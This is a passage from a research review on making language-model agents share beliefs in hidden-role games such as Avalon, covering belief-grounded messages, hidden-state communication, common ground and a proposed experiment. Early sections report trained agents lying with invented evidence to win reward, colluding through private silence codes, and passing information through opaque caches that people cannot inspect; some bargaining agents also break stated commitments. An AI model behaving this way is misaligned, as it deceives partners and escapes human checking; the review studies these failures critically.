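So the experiment is strong evidence that accurate beliefs help crewmates win, but weaker evidence that communication does. All the versions compared could talk, so the results don't show how often the trained crewmates would have won without chat. Their better beliefs could have helped them vote well based on what they had seen themselves.

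Sarkar and colleagues also trained new impostors against the crewmates, then new crewmates against those impostors, and repeated the process. The crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the training run. The impostors learned to sound like crewmates and to accuse others in return. This sometimes worked, especially on crewmates who hadn't witnessed the murder, but it didn't make the discussions useless. The result is encouraging for Avalon, although the impostor in this game is alone, with no partner to support its story, and the crewmates can report what they have seen.

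### Winning without honest talk

When the penalty for departing from the base model's language was too weak during training, the crewmates began to produce random tokens and stopped improving. They also sometimes used the codes for game actions, such as moving to another room, in the middle of a discussion. Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to predict its next observation, so that it continued to practice producing ordinary text.

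In a stranger failure, crewmates learned to stay silent by outputting a blank line when their turn came. Only the impostor spoke, so everyone voted the speaker out. The crewmates won nearly every game this way at first. Their silence works like the secret password in hidden-role theory, and it fails as soon as the impostor learns to keep quiet too. The speaking reward wouldn't discourage it, because the silence leads the crewmates to the right suspect.

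To prevent such agreements, the researchers kept one crewmate fixed on the listening-only model, so the others had to play with a teammate that wouldn't follow a new convention. Training with varied or fixed partners discourages private codes in general, because a signal is less useful if one teammate can't learn it.

The crewmates also lied, often making up evidence against the actual impostor. In one recorded game, a crewmate said that Red had killed Blue in room (1, 0). The body was Purple's and lay in room (2, 0), and Blue was still alive and spoke next. The group voted out Red, who was the impostor.

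This happens because the speaker is rewarded when listeners end up believing the truth, even if it lied to convince them. In the example with Green, Red's true statement raised the sum from 1.0 to 1.4, earning Red 0.4. If Red had falsely claimed to have watched the murder, listeners might have become more certain of the truth about Green, raising the sum to 2.0 and earning Red 1.0.

The lies can lead to the right vote, but when a crewmate is sincerely wrong, false evidence makes the mistake more convincing. Listeners who train with such speakers may also learn that "I saw Green leave the room" means only "I suspect Green." That would be language drift even though the English is still correct, and a new human partner would take the sentence literally. Sarkar and colleagues consider the behavior potentially dangerous outside the game and call for training that rewards truthfulness. Such training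 could compare each claim with what the speaker had observed and believed, since the program records both.

For Avalon, this speaking reward would also need a penalty for raising the Assassin's belief that the speaker is Merlin. Without the penalty, a model trained to play Merlin would get the highest reward by naming both spies at once, even if this revealed its role to the Assassin.

### Sending hidden states instead of words

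Language models can also communicate without words. As a model processes text, it stores lists of numbers called keys and values for each token at each of its layers. The model uses this store, called the KV cache, to generate the next token. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how to join one agent's cache to another's, so that the second agent continues as though it had read the first one's text. The method assumes both agents are copies of the same model. Different models need a trained adapter to translate between their caches.

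These systems send the numbers themselves, whereas DIAL's agents sent single bits in play. One model therefore doesn't have to write a message, and the other doesn't have to read it. A cache can also hold details that a short message would leave out. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports that when the two models had different information, communication was 8.5 times as fast as text and accuracy improved. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that when the receiver lacked the sender's context, its method beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models.

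*Draft-KV* (2026) describes another system, Thought Communication (2025), which sorts the hidden factors behind agents' states into those the agents share and those private to one agent. This resembles the division between public and private beliefs, but the factors are learned in training and don't come with labels such as "player 3 is a spy".

Other evidence is less favorable. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which hidden messages did as well as text but never better. It also cites an audit which found that overall accuracy doesn't show how much the message contributed. An adapter trained on a task might improve the receiver's answers whatever the sender transmits. The right test is whether accuracy depends on which message arrives, which *Draft-KV* examines.

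Hidden messages are unsuitable for games with human players, because a person can't read a cache, question it or quote it in a later argument. A cache may also reveal too much. If Merlin's instructions include its role, the cache made from them will probably carry traces of that role, and Merlin couldn't easily share a suspicion without sharing those traces too.

A false claim would also be much harder for a person to find in a cache than in English text. The invented murder in room (1, 0) was easy to spot because the claim was in English and the game had a record of the facts. *Draft-KV* trains its messages so that readable text can be reconstructed from them, but this helps a person check the agents only if the text includes whatever the receiver acts on.

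## Keeping beliefs shared during a conversation

Suppose player 2 in a five-player game of Avalon tells the others that player 5 is a spy. All five players now have the message, but that doesn't make its content a shared belief. Player 4 may suspect player 2 of lying, or may agree without saying so, and either way player 2 can't count on player 4's vote. The same problem arises for software agents that exchange caches instead of English.

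### What a message adds to the common ground

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed the best-known account of common ground. A proposition is common ground if everyone in the conversation accepts it, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting a proposition only means treating it as true for the purposes of the conversation, so players can accept that player 3 is loyal while they work out a plan, without believing it.

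On this account, an assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground, and the others can refuse it. But the fact that someone made the assertion becomes common ground without anyone's consent, because everyone saw it happen. After player 2 accuses player 5, all the players know that the accusation was made, even if none of the others suspect player 5. Copies of one program could all update on that fact and keep an identical public belief, even with two liars in the game, but the same words can make the beliefs of people and separately built agents diverge.

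In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people deal with this. They call the process grounding, which here means establishing mutual understanding rather than tying words to beliefs. The speaker presents something, such as "I don't trust three," and the listener then gives evidence of having understood it. Player 4 might ask whether "three" means the player or the third mission, and after the answer say "okay" or propose a team that fits it. The process ends when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. (Clark and Brennan call this second phase acceptance, but player 4 can understand the accusation perfectly and still think it false.)

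### How much agreement is enough

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) showed that agents can't reach common knowledge by sending messages that might get lost. It illustrated this with the coordinated-attack problem. Two generals will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will be destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn" and waits for a reply confirming that the message arrived. The second general replies, but can't be sure that the reply arrived.

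More replies don't help. Suppose some plan guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, and consider the case in which they attack after the fewest successful deliveries. The general who sent the last delivered message can't tell whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. The other general must then attack without it too, or the sender would attack alone. So both would also attack after one fewer delivery, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest. The only safe plans are to attack without any messages or not to attack at all.

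In practice, the generals can get close enough. Suppose each messenger gets through 90% of the time. If the first general attacks without waiting for a reply, there is a 10% risk of a lone attack. Waiting for one reply lowers that risk only to 9% and also lowers the chance of a joint attack from 90% to 81%. If the first general instead sends five messengers with the same order and attacks without waiting, the risk of a lone attack falls to 1 in 100,000.

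Most tasks need only this weaker kind of agreement, in which each agent is confident enough that the others will do their part. A general should attack if

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

where *p* is the probability that the other general attacks, *G* is the gain from attacking together and *L* is the loss from attacking alone. If the loss is nine times the gain, *p* must be above 90%. In Avalon, a rejected proposal usually costs little, so player 2 can act on a fairly weak expectation of how player 4 will vote. The exception is the fifth proposal of a round, when a rejection would lose the game.

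### Bargaining over wood, stone and gold

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested whether language models can reach working agreements by talking. Pairs of agents played 720 games of four rounds each. In each round, they shared a supply such as 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold, and each agent had a budget and three private projects that turned certain materials into points. The agents could send up to five messages each before placing their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, both agents got nothing.

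The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, tested in every pairing. Each could find the best joint solution to every scenario when working alone with full information.

Even agents with compatible goals can get in each other's way. In one scenario, each agent has two ways to earn its maximum of 10 points, but half of the combinations fail:

| | Second agent orders 3 gold, 3 stone | Second agent orders 4 gold, 6 wood |
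|---|---|---|
| First agent orders 1 gold, 6 wood | 10 points each | Nothing (12 wood ordered) |
| First agent orders 3 gold, 1 wood | 10 points each | Nothing (7 gold ordered) |

Yao and colleagues varied how much the agents' goals conflicted. They measured this by dividing the best possible joint score by the sum of what each agent could score with the whole supply to itself. A ratio of 1 means the goals are fully compatible. Joint efficiency is a pair's actual score divided by its best possible joint score.

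| Compatibility ratio | Efficiency, no talk | Efficiency, talk | Orders too large, no talk | Orders too large, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

These averages come only from pairs of copies of the same model. Talk helped all three models, but the silent agents also did worse than they had to. They could have followed a rule that nobody takes more than half of any material, which makes excessive orders impossible. In the example above, that rule would earn both agents their full 10 points. In three of the published scenarios with the most conflict, it would earn 76%, 95% and 100% of the best joint score, all above the 63.2% that pairs averaged by talking. As with the list of trios in Avalon, some of the value of talk here may come from settling on a plan that the agents could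 have agreed on beforehand. (The game told each agent to maximize its own reward, however, so an agent might not have kept to such a rule.)

When goals conflicted most, two different models could work together better than two copies of the same model. Claude and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% together, while two copies of Claude reached 63.7% and two of GPT-5 mini reached 68.2%. But in Hayler and colleagues' tests of zero-shot coordination, where agents couldn't talk beforehand, different models usually did worse together than copies did.

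### When agents could see each other's goals

The agents may have fallen short because they didn't learn enough about each other's projects. To test this, Yao and colleagues ran another 120 games in which GPT-5 mini and Qwen could see each other's projects before talking. They compared these with the same pair's ordinary games.

| | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
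| Rounds with orders too large | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds reaching the best joint score | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with incompatible pictures of the situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds in which an agent broke a stated commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Another language model made the judgments in the last two rows, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators. Still, showing the agents each other's projects almost eliminated misunderstandings about the situation, but they reached the best joint score no more often and broke promises about as often. Knowing a partner's goals evidently doesn't give two agents a joint plan or make them follow one.

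The best joint score may also be the wrong standard for judging agents told to maximize their own rewards. When goals conflict, reaching that score can require one agent to give up points for the other, and an agent that refuses hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything.

### Why the agreements fell short

Yao and colleagues describe four failure modes.

In half the games, one agent lost its memory after every round. The share of rounds with the best joint score was 7.7 percentage points lower in these games for Qwen and 6.3 points lower for GPT-5 mini. Claude did slightly better with the resets, perhaps because it used more of its available messages and so rebuilt an understanding each time.

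**Anchoring.** Agents often stuck with an early plan. After rounds that went through but fell short of the best score, they repeated exactly the same orders 29.2% of the time. Memory made this worse. The rate was 40.7% when both agents remembered and 15.9% with resets. Seeing each other's projects also raised the rate for GPT-5 mini and Qwen, from 23.1% to 46.7%. These agents apparently saw no reason to reconsider their plan.

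In 12.5% of rounds, both agents ordered the same amount of some material. Yao and colleagues see these equal splits as a way to avoid finding out what the other agent needs. But 48.8% of these rounds missed the best joint score, compared with about 48% of all rounds. If both figures include rounds with excessive orders, equal splits did about as well as the agents' other approaches.

**Lost commitments.** Agents sometimes agreed on quantities and then ordered something else. The judging model found a broken commitment in 41.7% of the rounds with excessive orders. In some cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new order from scratch without mentioning the proposal in its private notes. Yao and colleagues call this a failure of referential binding, meaning that the agent no longer connected "six stone" with its earlier promise. In other cases, the agent noticed a more profitable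 order and placed it, which looks more like self-interest than forgetting. The two problems would need different remedies.

They also tried changing the instructions in 20 games between Qwen and Claude. Telling agents to begin by sharing their projects raised the share of rounds with the best joint score from 20.7% to 28.8%. Telling them to reason about the other agent's goals lowered it to 16.3%. The samples are small, but the results don't support the idea that prompting agents to think harder about their partners is enough.

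### Speaking only when the pictures differ

In cooperative tasks, a mismatch in beliefs is easier to separate from a conflict of interest. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case in which tracking a partner's beliefs improved a team's results. The agents in its system, CoBel-World, do household chores in a simulator, where each can see only part of the house.

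Each agent keeps two kinds of belief in a simple formal language. One kind is about the house, such as "Alice believes Bob holds the banana." The other is about the partner's beliefs. If Bob says he found an apple in the bedroom, Alice records "Alice believes Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom." A language model updates these entries and predicts what both agents will do next. An agent sends a message only if it finds a relevant difference in what the two know or a likely conflict between their plans, such as both heading for the same room. Wang and colleagues call the updates Bayesian-style, but the entries have no probabilities.

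With GPT-4o, two such agents finished a set of chores in 52.3 steps, compared with 59.9 for the best rival system. In a second test, they delivered 85.1% of the objects they had to carry, compared with 80.7%, and used 64% fewer tokens on messages. The chores took 55 steps without the formal language and 68 without the component that updates and predicts beliefs.

That last figure suggests that modeling the partner matters much more than the notation. But the component that models the partner also decides when to speak, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better beliefs from that of better-timed messages. The system also helped when only one agent used it. In the carrying test with another model, two agents from the older CoELA system delivered 63%, a mixed pair 73%, and two CoBel-World agents 80%.

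### Talking about things nobody has seen

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, got the opposite result from another household task. A simulated robot and a simulated human started in different rooms and had to find and move objects together. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they completed 70.6% of tasks in silence and 52.9% when they could talk. Talking nearly stopped them from choosing the same action at the same moment, which silent pairs did 94% of the time. Success also fell with two other models. When messages no longer used up a turn, Sonnet's agents sent about 3.5 times as many, and success fell further, to 41.2%. (The study gives a sample of 80 tasks, but these percentages aren't possible with 80. They would fit 51.)

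To find out why, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared what the agents had seen with what they had heard. They measured the overlap between the two agents' sets of known objects and places:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|B_0\cap B_1|}{|B_0\cup B_1|}$$

Here *B*₀ and *B*₁ contain everything each agent has seen or its partner has mentioned. In silent pairs, the overlap between them reached 0.92 because both agents explored most of the house. In talking pairs, the overlap was 0.67 counting only what the agents had seen and 0.51 after adding what they had heard, so the messages seemed to make their beliefs less alike. Neither agent had seen about two-thirds of the objects mentioned. Without those objects, messages would have raised the overlap from 0.67 to about 0.86.

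Part of this effect comes from the measure itself. It adds every object in a message to the listener's beliefs, but adds it to the speaker's only if the speaker has seen it. An invented object therefore always counts as a disagreement, even if both agents believe it exists. The measure also assumes that a listener believes whatever it hears, an assumption that theories of common ground reject.

The invented objects still look like a serious problem. In one task, the agents came to share a false belief that they had finished, and they completed none of it. But the study doesn't test whether blocking messages about unseen objects would reverse the drop in success. A direct test would use an agent that can mention only objects in its own record, much as Avalocution bases its messages only on its table.

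### Good messages that add up badly

With more than two agents, each message also has to fit with everyone else's. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) had three directors guide one builder in stacking colored blocks. Each director could see one wall of the target structure, and the builder couldn't see it at all. The study tested fifteen models as the directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as the builder.

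The seven proprietary models sent better individual messages than the eight open ones. A grading model scored their messages 0.64 on average, compared with 0.50, for giving new information, using the sender's own view and acknowledging conflicts. But their teams made less progress, averaging 0.39 out of 1 compared with 0.53. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.63 on progress, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.29.

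The directors that made the best use of their own view also asked for more corrections. Each of the three directors could spot a different block to remove, but the builder could make only one move per turn, so some teams spent close to half of their 20 turns trying to remove blocks. Whether the builder made a good move depended less on the quality of each message than on whether the messages together pointed to one good move.

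*CRAFT* diagnoses a problem, and its ranking of models should be treated with some caution. The builder received up to five moves that were sure to bring the structure closer to the target, so it could make progress even with vague directions. This may have favored the directors that interfered least. The finding is still relevant to Avalon, where there may be no team that a majority will approve if several players honestly suspect different people.

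### Asking, confirming and repairing

The most direct remedy is to check that the other party has understood, as Clark and Brennan describe. Hernandez and Wilson (2026) tested instructions to do this in *PARLEY*. They first had pairs of GPT-4o agents hold 400 conversations across four types of puzzle. In one, an agent described abstract shapes to a partner who had to put them in order. In another, an agent with a map guided a partner who couldn't see it. The pairs solved 60.5% of the puzzles.

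The clearest difference between failed and successful conversations was whether agents used feedback. They failed to use it in 78.5% of failed conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. For example, one agent submitted a sequence of shapes, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence and then resubmitted the first. Vague or ambiguous communication was also more common in failed conversations (62.7%) than in successful ones (42.1%).

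Hernandez and Wilson then gave both agents six instructions, which included stating guesses as guesses, changing strategy after two failures and confirming shared understanding before going on. In 200 new conversations, success rose to 70.5%. The overall gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.019), but the gains on individual puzzles were not. Because the agents received all six instructions together, the result can't show how much confirming shared understanding contributed.

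Confirmation can also make a shared mistake harder to correct. In one puzzle, a checking tool reported that one square was still wrong, but both agents declared the grids a perfect match and blamed the tool. They had reached mutual acceptance of a false belief. Agents therefore need to check their beliefs against outside evidence as well as with each other. Avalon provides little such evidence until a mission fails.

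### Writing it down

With a shared written record, agents don't have to rely on one another's memory of the conversation. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, ran an experiment in which two agents could communicate only through a store for notes. Each agent held half of an arithmetic problem and needed the other's result to solve it. Nobody told the agents that others could read the store.

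When two GPT-6 Astra agents shared a store, both submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in an independently built one. When each agent had a private store, they never both did. The agents also had to look at the shared store again after their partner had written in it. Removing the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting" cut the runs in which any agent read another's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Other models failed at an earlier step, because they seldom or never wrote down an intermediate result.

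A record makes information available, but agents share that information only if one writes it and another reads it. The reader also has to judge whether to rely on it. In one run, entries didn't show who had written them, and two agents with unrelated problems saved their answers under the same name, so the second answer overwrote the first. The first agent read the new number, decided it was wrong and submitted its own answer.

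Larger teams have to maintain their records too. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists clutter, agents competing to write to it, and a lack of access control as problems with naive shared memory. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes a team of people and agents that kept notes, definitions and past work in a common repository. This helped the team agree on terms, but they had to keep working to maintain a shared understanding. When they worked through one question together, three members reached three different answers.

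Avalon already has a reliable record of votes and missions. Agents could add a log of who claimed what, which would help those that see only the current round's chat, as GRAIL's language model does. Each entry should attribute the claim, as in "player 2 claimed that player 5 is a spy," because recording the accusation as a fact would let a spy write falsehoods into everyone's memory. The spies would also see everything in the log.

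### Promising actions instead of reporting beliefs

In another approach, agents share commitments instead of beliefs. This approach grew out of a dispute over languages that software agents used in the 1990s. The standard definitions of these languages described messages in terms of the sender's mental state. To "inform" another agent of something, the sender had to believe it and intend the other agent to believe it too.

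In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected to defining messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, because nobody could check whether an agent followed such a definition. Agents from different companies can't inspect one another's internal states, so an observer can't tell whether an agent believes what it says. Singh proposed defining messages by the public obligations they create, which an observer can compare with what the agent later does.

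The objection applies to grounding language in beliefs. If "player 5 is a spy" means that the speaker gives this a high probability, the other players can't verify that the speaker used the sentence correctly. Developers can check this in the laboratory or after a game, if the agent keeps a table like DeepRole's and the program saves it. Players would need that check during the game, but revealing the tables then would end it.

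A commitment can be conditional. The notation *C*(*d*, *c*, *p*, *q*) means that agent *d* owes agent *c* the result *q* once *p* has happened. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, built a system in which Minecraft agents exchange such commitments. For two agents making a crafting table, the pair of obligations might be

$$C(A,B,\top,H),\qquad C(B,A,H,T)$$

The symbol ⊤ means there is no condition, so A must hand over the planks (*H*). Once B receives them, it must build the table and deliver it (*T*). Each message lists, in a compact code, the sender's own steps and the steps it requests from its partner. The program checks that the two sets fit together, carries them out and inspects the inventories to confirm the handover.

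Using a compact code instead of free-form dialogue made coordination faster but not more successful. Small trained models completed all 128 test tasks either way, but the code cut the median time to reach a commitment from 7.1 to 2.3 seconds. Putting the same information in a longer format took almost as long as dialogue, so most of the time saved came from brevity. The larger DeepSeek model succeeded 768 out of 768 times with the code and 766 out of 768 times with dialogue. Committing to several steps at once, instead of one at a time, did raise success on unfamiliar types of task, from 91.3% to 98.1%.

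Zhu and colleagues also found that agents can keep a commitment that is wrong for the task, so checking whether agents keep their commitments can't replace having correct beliefs about what to commit to. They gave DeepSeek's agents misleading feedback about who should do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and fulfilled all of them, but no trial met the original task's requirements.

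Because the program carries out the agreed steps itself, *GenCoord* also avoids the failures to act on agreements that Yao and colleagues observed. However, its agents had no reason to cheat, so it doesn't show how well agents would keep their commitments in a negotiation.

Avalon players can make checkable promises about their votes. If player 2 says, "I'll reject any team that includes player 5," everyone can check that at the next vote on such a team, whatever player 2 really thinks. The promise also gives player 4 a reason to propose a different team. But a spy can make the same promise about a loyal player and keep it, so a kept promise doesn't prove loyalty. A loyal player may also have good reason to break a promise after getting new evidence from a failed mission. A conditional promise, such as "I'll reject player 5 unless the next mission fails without them," allows for new evidence,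 and the other players can still check it.

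## Testing whether belief grounding improves coordination

Many of the experiments so far changed several things at once. To find out whether basing messages on beliefs helps, researchers would have to give every agent the same methods for calculating beliefs and choosing moves, and change only the messages.

DeepRole, built by Serrino and colleagues, suits this experiment because its networks already take the belief table as an input. A message can therefore affect the agent's moves the same way a vote does, by changing the table.

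### Six versions of the chat

The Resistance players would use one of six channels:

- Silence, as in the original DeepRole.
- Free talk, in which a language model writes whatever it likes. It knows the public record and the player's role but can't see the table.
- Sentences from the public belief.
- Sentences from the speaker's private belief.
- The private belief itself, sent as numbers.
- Shuffled messages, which are private-belief sentences from the same stage of other games.

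In every channel that allows talk, the spies could send anything a loyal player could. All the channels would have the same limits on how often players speak and how much they say.

Merlin needs a special rule, because Merlin's private belief puts 100% on one pair of spies and would give Merlin away. One option is to mix what Merlin knows with what an ordinary Resistance player in the same seat would believe:

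$$b_{\text{spoken}}=(1-\lambda)\,b_{\text{ordinary}}+\lambda\,b_{\text{Merlin}}$$

If an ordinary player would be 50% suspicious of player 3, and Merlin knows that player 3 is a spy, setting *λ* to 0.3 gives a spoken belief of 65%. But an Assassin running the same program would see that an ordinary player wouldn't report 65%. If Merlin used words instead, he might describe either number as "player 3 might be a spy", which would protect him but give his teammates no extra information. The researchers would have to choose *λ* in practice games and fix it before the real test.

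### What each comparison would show

| Comparison | What it isolates | Result that would count against the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Free talk and silence | Whether ordinary communication helps | None, since this doesn't test grounding |
| Private-belief sentences and free talk | Whether basing talk on beliefs helps | The sentences win no more games |
| Private-belief sentences and shuffled messages | Whether the content matters | Shuffling makes no difference |
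| Private-belief and public-belief sentences | What the speaker's own knowledge adds | The private sentences help no more, or expose Merlin too often |
| Private-belief sentences and numbers | Whether language adds anything to the belief | Numbers do as well, even with people |

The main test compares private-belief sentences with free talk. Because messages affect moves only through the table, free talk can't do better simply by letting identical agents agree on a plan. It could still do worse because the language model didn't have the probabilities, so the researchers should also test a version in which the model can see the table but can write anything. If that version does as well as the belief sentences, messages have to be informed by the beliefs but don't have to be limited to stating them.

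Shuffled messages will mislead a listener that relies on the chat, so the performance gap between real and shuffled messages overstates how much the real ones help. Agents should also coordinate better with real messages than with no messages.

Public-belief sentences are a useful check when all the agents are identical. They contain nothing the listeners haven't already calculated, so the win rate should be the same as when the agents are silent. If it rises, the agents have probably found a way to pass hidden information through the wording or timing.

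### Messages that change nothing

An agent's messages can be closely related to its beliefs without affecting what other agents do. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling, in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages from others change its behavior.

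They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both agents could see the payoffs, exchange symbols and then act at the same time. The payoffs changed every round. To measure signaling, they calculated how much an agent's message *m* revealed about its own next action *a*:

$$SC=\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The score is zero if an agent's messages are unrelated to its moves. In the smallest games it averaged 0.20, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The score was still 0.20, even though neither agent could have been using the other's messages.

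The relationship was a side effect of the agents' design. One network produced both the action and the message, so the message contained some information about the action. When separate networks produced them, the score fell to 0.03.

A belief-grounded agent shows positive signaling automatically, because its table determines what it says. Finding that its messages match its beliefs is therefore no evidence that it communicates. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) makes the more general point that a receiver may be ignoring a message, however informative it is.

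To test for listening, researchers can freeze a game, swap in different messages and see whether the listener's next action changes. Lowe and colleagues call this the causal influence of communication. For a single position, it is

$$CIC=\sum_m p(m)\sum_a p(a\mid m)\log\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose player 2 could hear either of two equally likely messages, and would approve the proposed team 80% of the time after one and 20% after the other. The influence is then about 0.19. If player 2 would approve half the time after either message, the influence is zero. In the 2019 experiment, the influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

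This needs to be calculated separately for each position. If player 2 believes player 3 is a spy, player 2 should reject teams with player 3 and may become more willing to approve teams without them. Player 2's average approval rate across all teams might therefore not change, and a measure based on that average would miss that player 2 had listened.

Measuring actions alone can also miss a listener that considers an accusation and rightly dismisses it as a lie. Peters and colleagues count this as positive listening, but Lowe and colleagues don't. Recording the table before and after each message would help distinguish such a listener from one that ignores the chat. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures belief changes this way for 40 configurations of open language models playing Werewolf. It concludes that models with up to 120 billion parameters still can't reliably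 combine a message's content with how far they should trust its source.

Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing communication by switching off the channel after training. A neural network may fail only because it was never trained on empty messages. The silent agents should therefore be built to play without communicating, as DeepRole was.

### New partners and better spies

The researchers should test all six channels with identical agents, then with unfamiliar agents, and then with people. Each unfamiliar agent would calculate beliefs in its own way and use the same method in every channel. These agents could come from a varied pool, as in *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), which trains agents to speak persuasively. The paper tests them in 500 matches each of Werewolf, Avalon and a one-night version of Werewolf, drawing every player at random from the available agents.

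Public-belief sentences might help these partners, who may have read the votes differently. Free talk may also work better, since the new partners can act on suggested plans. A win that comes from better plans would be weak evidence about belief grounding, so researchers would then have to sort messages by purpose, as in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026). In that study, about 36% of Gemini's messages coordinated timing, compared with 22% of those from Gemma, a family of open models.

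Asking an agent whether its messages are clear isn't enough. Hayler and colleagues found that agents justified their own convention as the one "natural" choice, even though other agents chose differently.

When people play, the numbers should appear as one suspicion level per player, because they can't be expected to interpret a probability for every possible pair of spies during a game. Players could also enter their intended vote before reading the chat, as in the study with Cicero. The game record would then show whether any change in their vote was for the better.

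The experiment should test each channel first against spies trained against silent opponents, then against spies retrained for that channel. Spies that have never encountered the new messages may not know how to imitate them, so an early gain could disappear after retraining. The spies in the silent games need the same amount of extra training. If belief-based talk beats free talk only before the spies adapt, the proposal has failed in the setting that matters most.

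### What to measure

The main outcome is the Resistance's win rate, but the test should also measure separately how often the Resistance wins three missions and how often the Assassin then names Merlin. Suppose a new channel raises the chance of winning three missions from 55% to 70%, but also raises the chance that the Assassin then names Merlin from 35% to 50%. The Resistance's win rate falls slightly, from 35.8% to 35%, even though the players choose much better teams.

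The Assassin should also guess in games where fewer than three missions succeed, but that guess should not count toward the result. Otherwise, a channel whose players win more missions will be judged on a different mix of games.

To measure the accuracy of beliefs, researchers can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where 1 means the player is a spy and 0 means loyal:

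$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j-y_j)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Gao and colleagues reported an average of 0.160 in Werewolf, but that average includes the werewolves, who already know their teammates. In Avalon, the score should cover only ordinary Resistance players. Calibration should be judged separately, because an agent can know almost nothing about who the spies are and still be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the players it rates 70% likely to be spies are spies.

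Agreement between teammates should be measured separately because the Resistance has only three of the five votes. If both spies vote the other way, all three loyal players must vote together to outvote them. Suppose each loyal player votes correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 51% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, that rises to 80%, even though no player has become more accurate. This gain is coordination in the strict sense, and it may be part of what GRAIL's teams gained from listening. The measure should count only agreement on the correct vote, since players can also agree on a mistake.

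Finally, communication takes time and computing power. Across its tests, Wang and colleagues' belief-based system communicated 64 to 79% less than rival systems. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, games with GRAIL used about 4,000 output tokens, compared with about 45,000 for games with reasoning agents. Researchers should report the number of messages and tokens alongside the win rate and, when people play, how long each game took.

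### How many games it would take

Silent copies of DeepRole won 34.4% of their games as the Resistance. Suppose a new channel raised this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each condition needs

$$n=\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,\big[0.344(0.656)+0.40(0.60)\big]}{(0.40-0.344)^2}\approx 1{,}166$$

games. (A version of the formula that pools the two win rates gives 1,169.) The numbers 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power.

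The count is of games rather than players. If the researchers treated each game's three Resistance players as separate results and stopped after 389 games, they would have only about a 37% chance of detecting the rise.

Using the same deals in both conditions slightly reduces the number of games needed. Gao and colleagues did this with 200 starting seeds in Werewolf. On 58 seeds the villagers won only with belief summaries, and on 21 they won only without them. Those figures imply that pairing reduced the variance of the difference by about 10%, which would bring 1,166 games down to about 1,050. The small reduction suggests that most of the luck comes from what happens after the deal.

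The same study shows how noisy win rates are. The villagers won 39% of 200 games with belief summaries, but 30% of 100 games when the researchers repeated the condition with more games running at once. Language-model errors don't explain the gap, since neither run had any, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The difference between two kinds of talk will probably be smaller than the difference between talk and silence. Detecting a rise from 40% to 42% takes almost 9,500 games per condition. Testing many comparisons also increases the risk of a false positive. Correcting for five tests by lowering the significance level from 5% to 1% raises the number of games needed per condition from 1,166 to 1,735. It would be better to choose the comparison of private-belief sentences with free talk as the main test in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

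These numbers are manageable when the players are software. Six channels, two kinds of artificial partner and two kinds of spy make 24 conditions, which need about 28,000 games at 1,166 per condition. Serrino and colleagues simulated more than 20,000 games for each group of agents they tested. Language models make this more expensive, since a game with GRAIL uses about 126,000 input tokens, or roughly 147 million for the 1,166 games in one condition.

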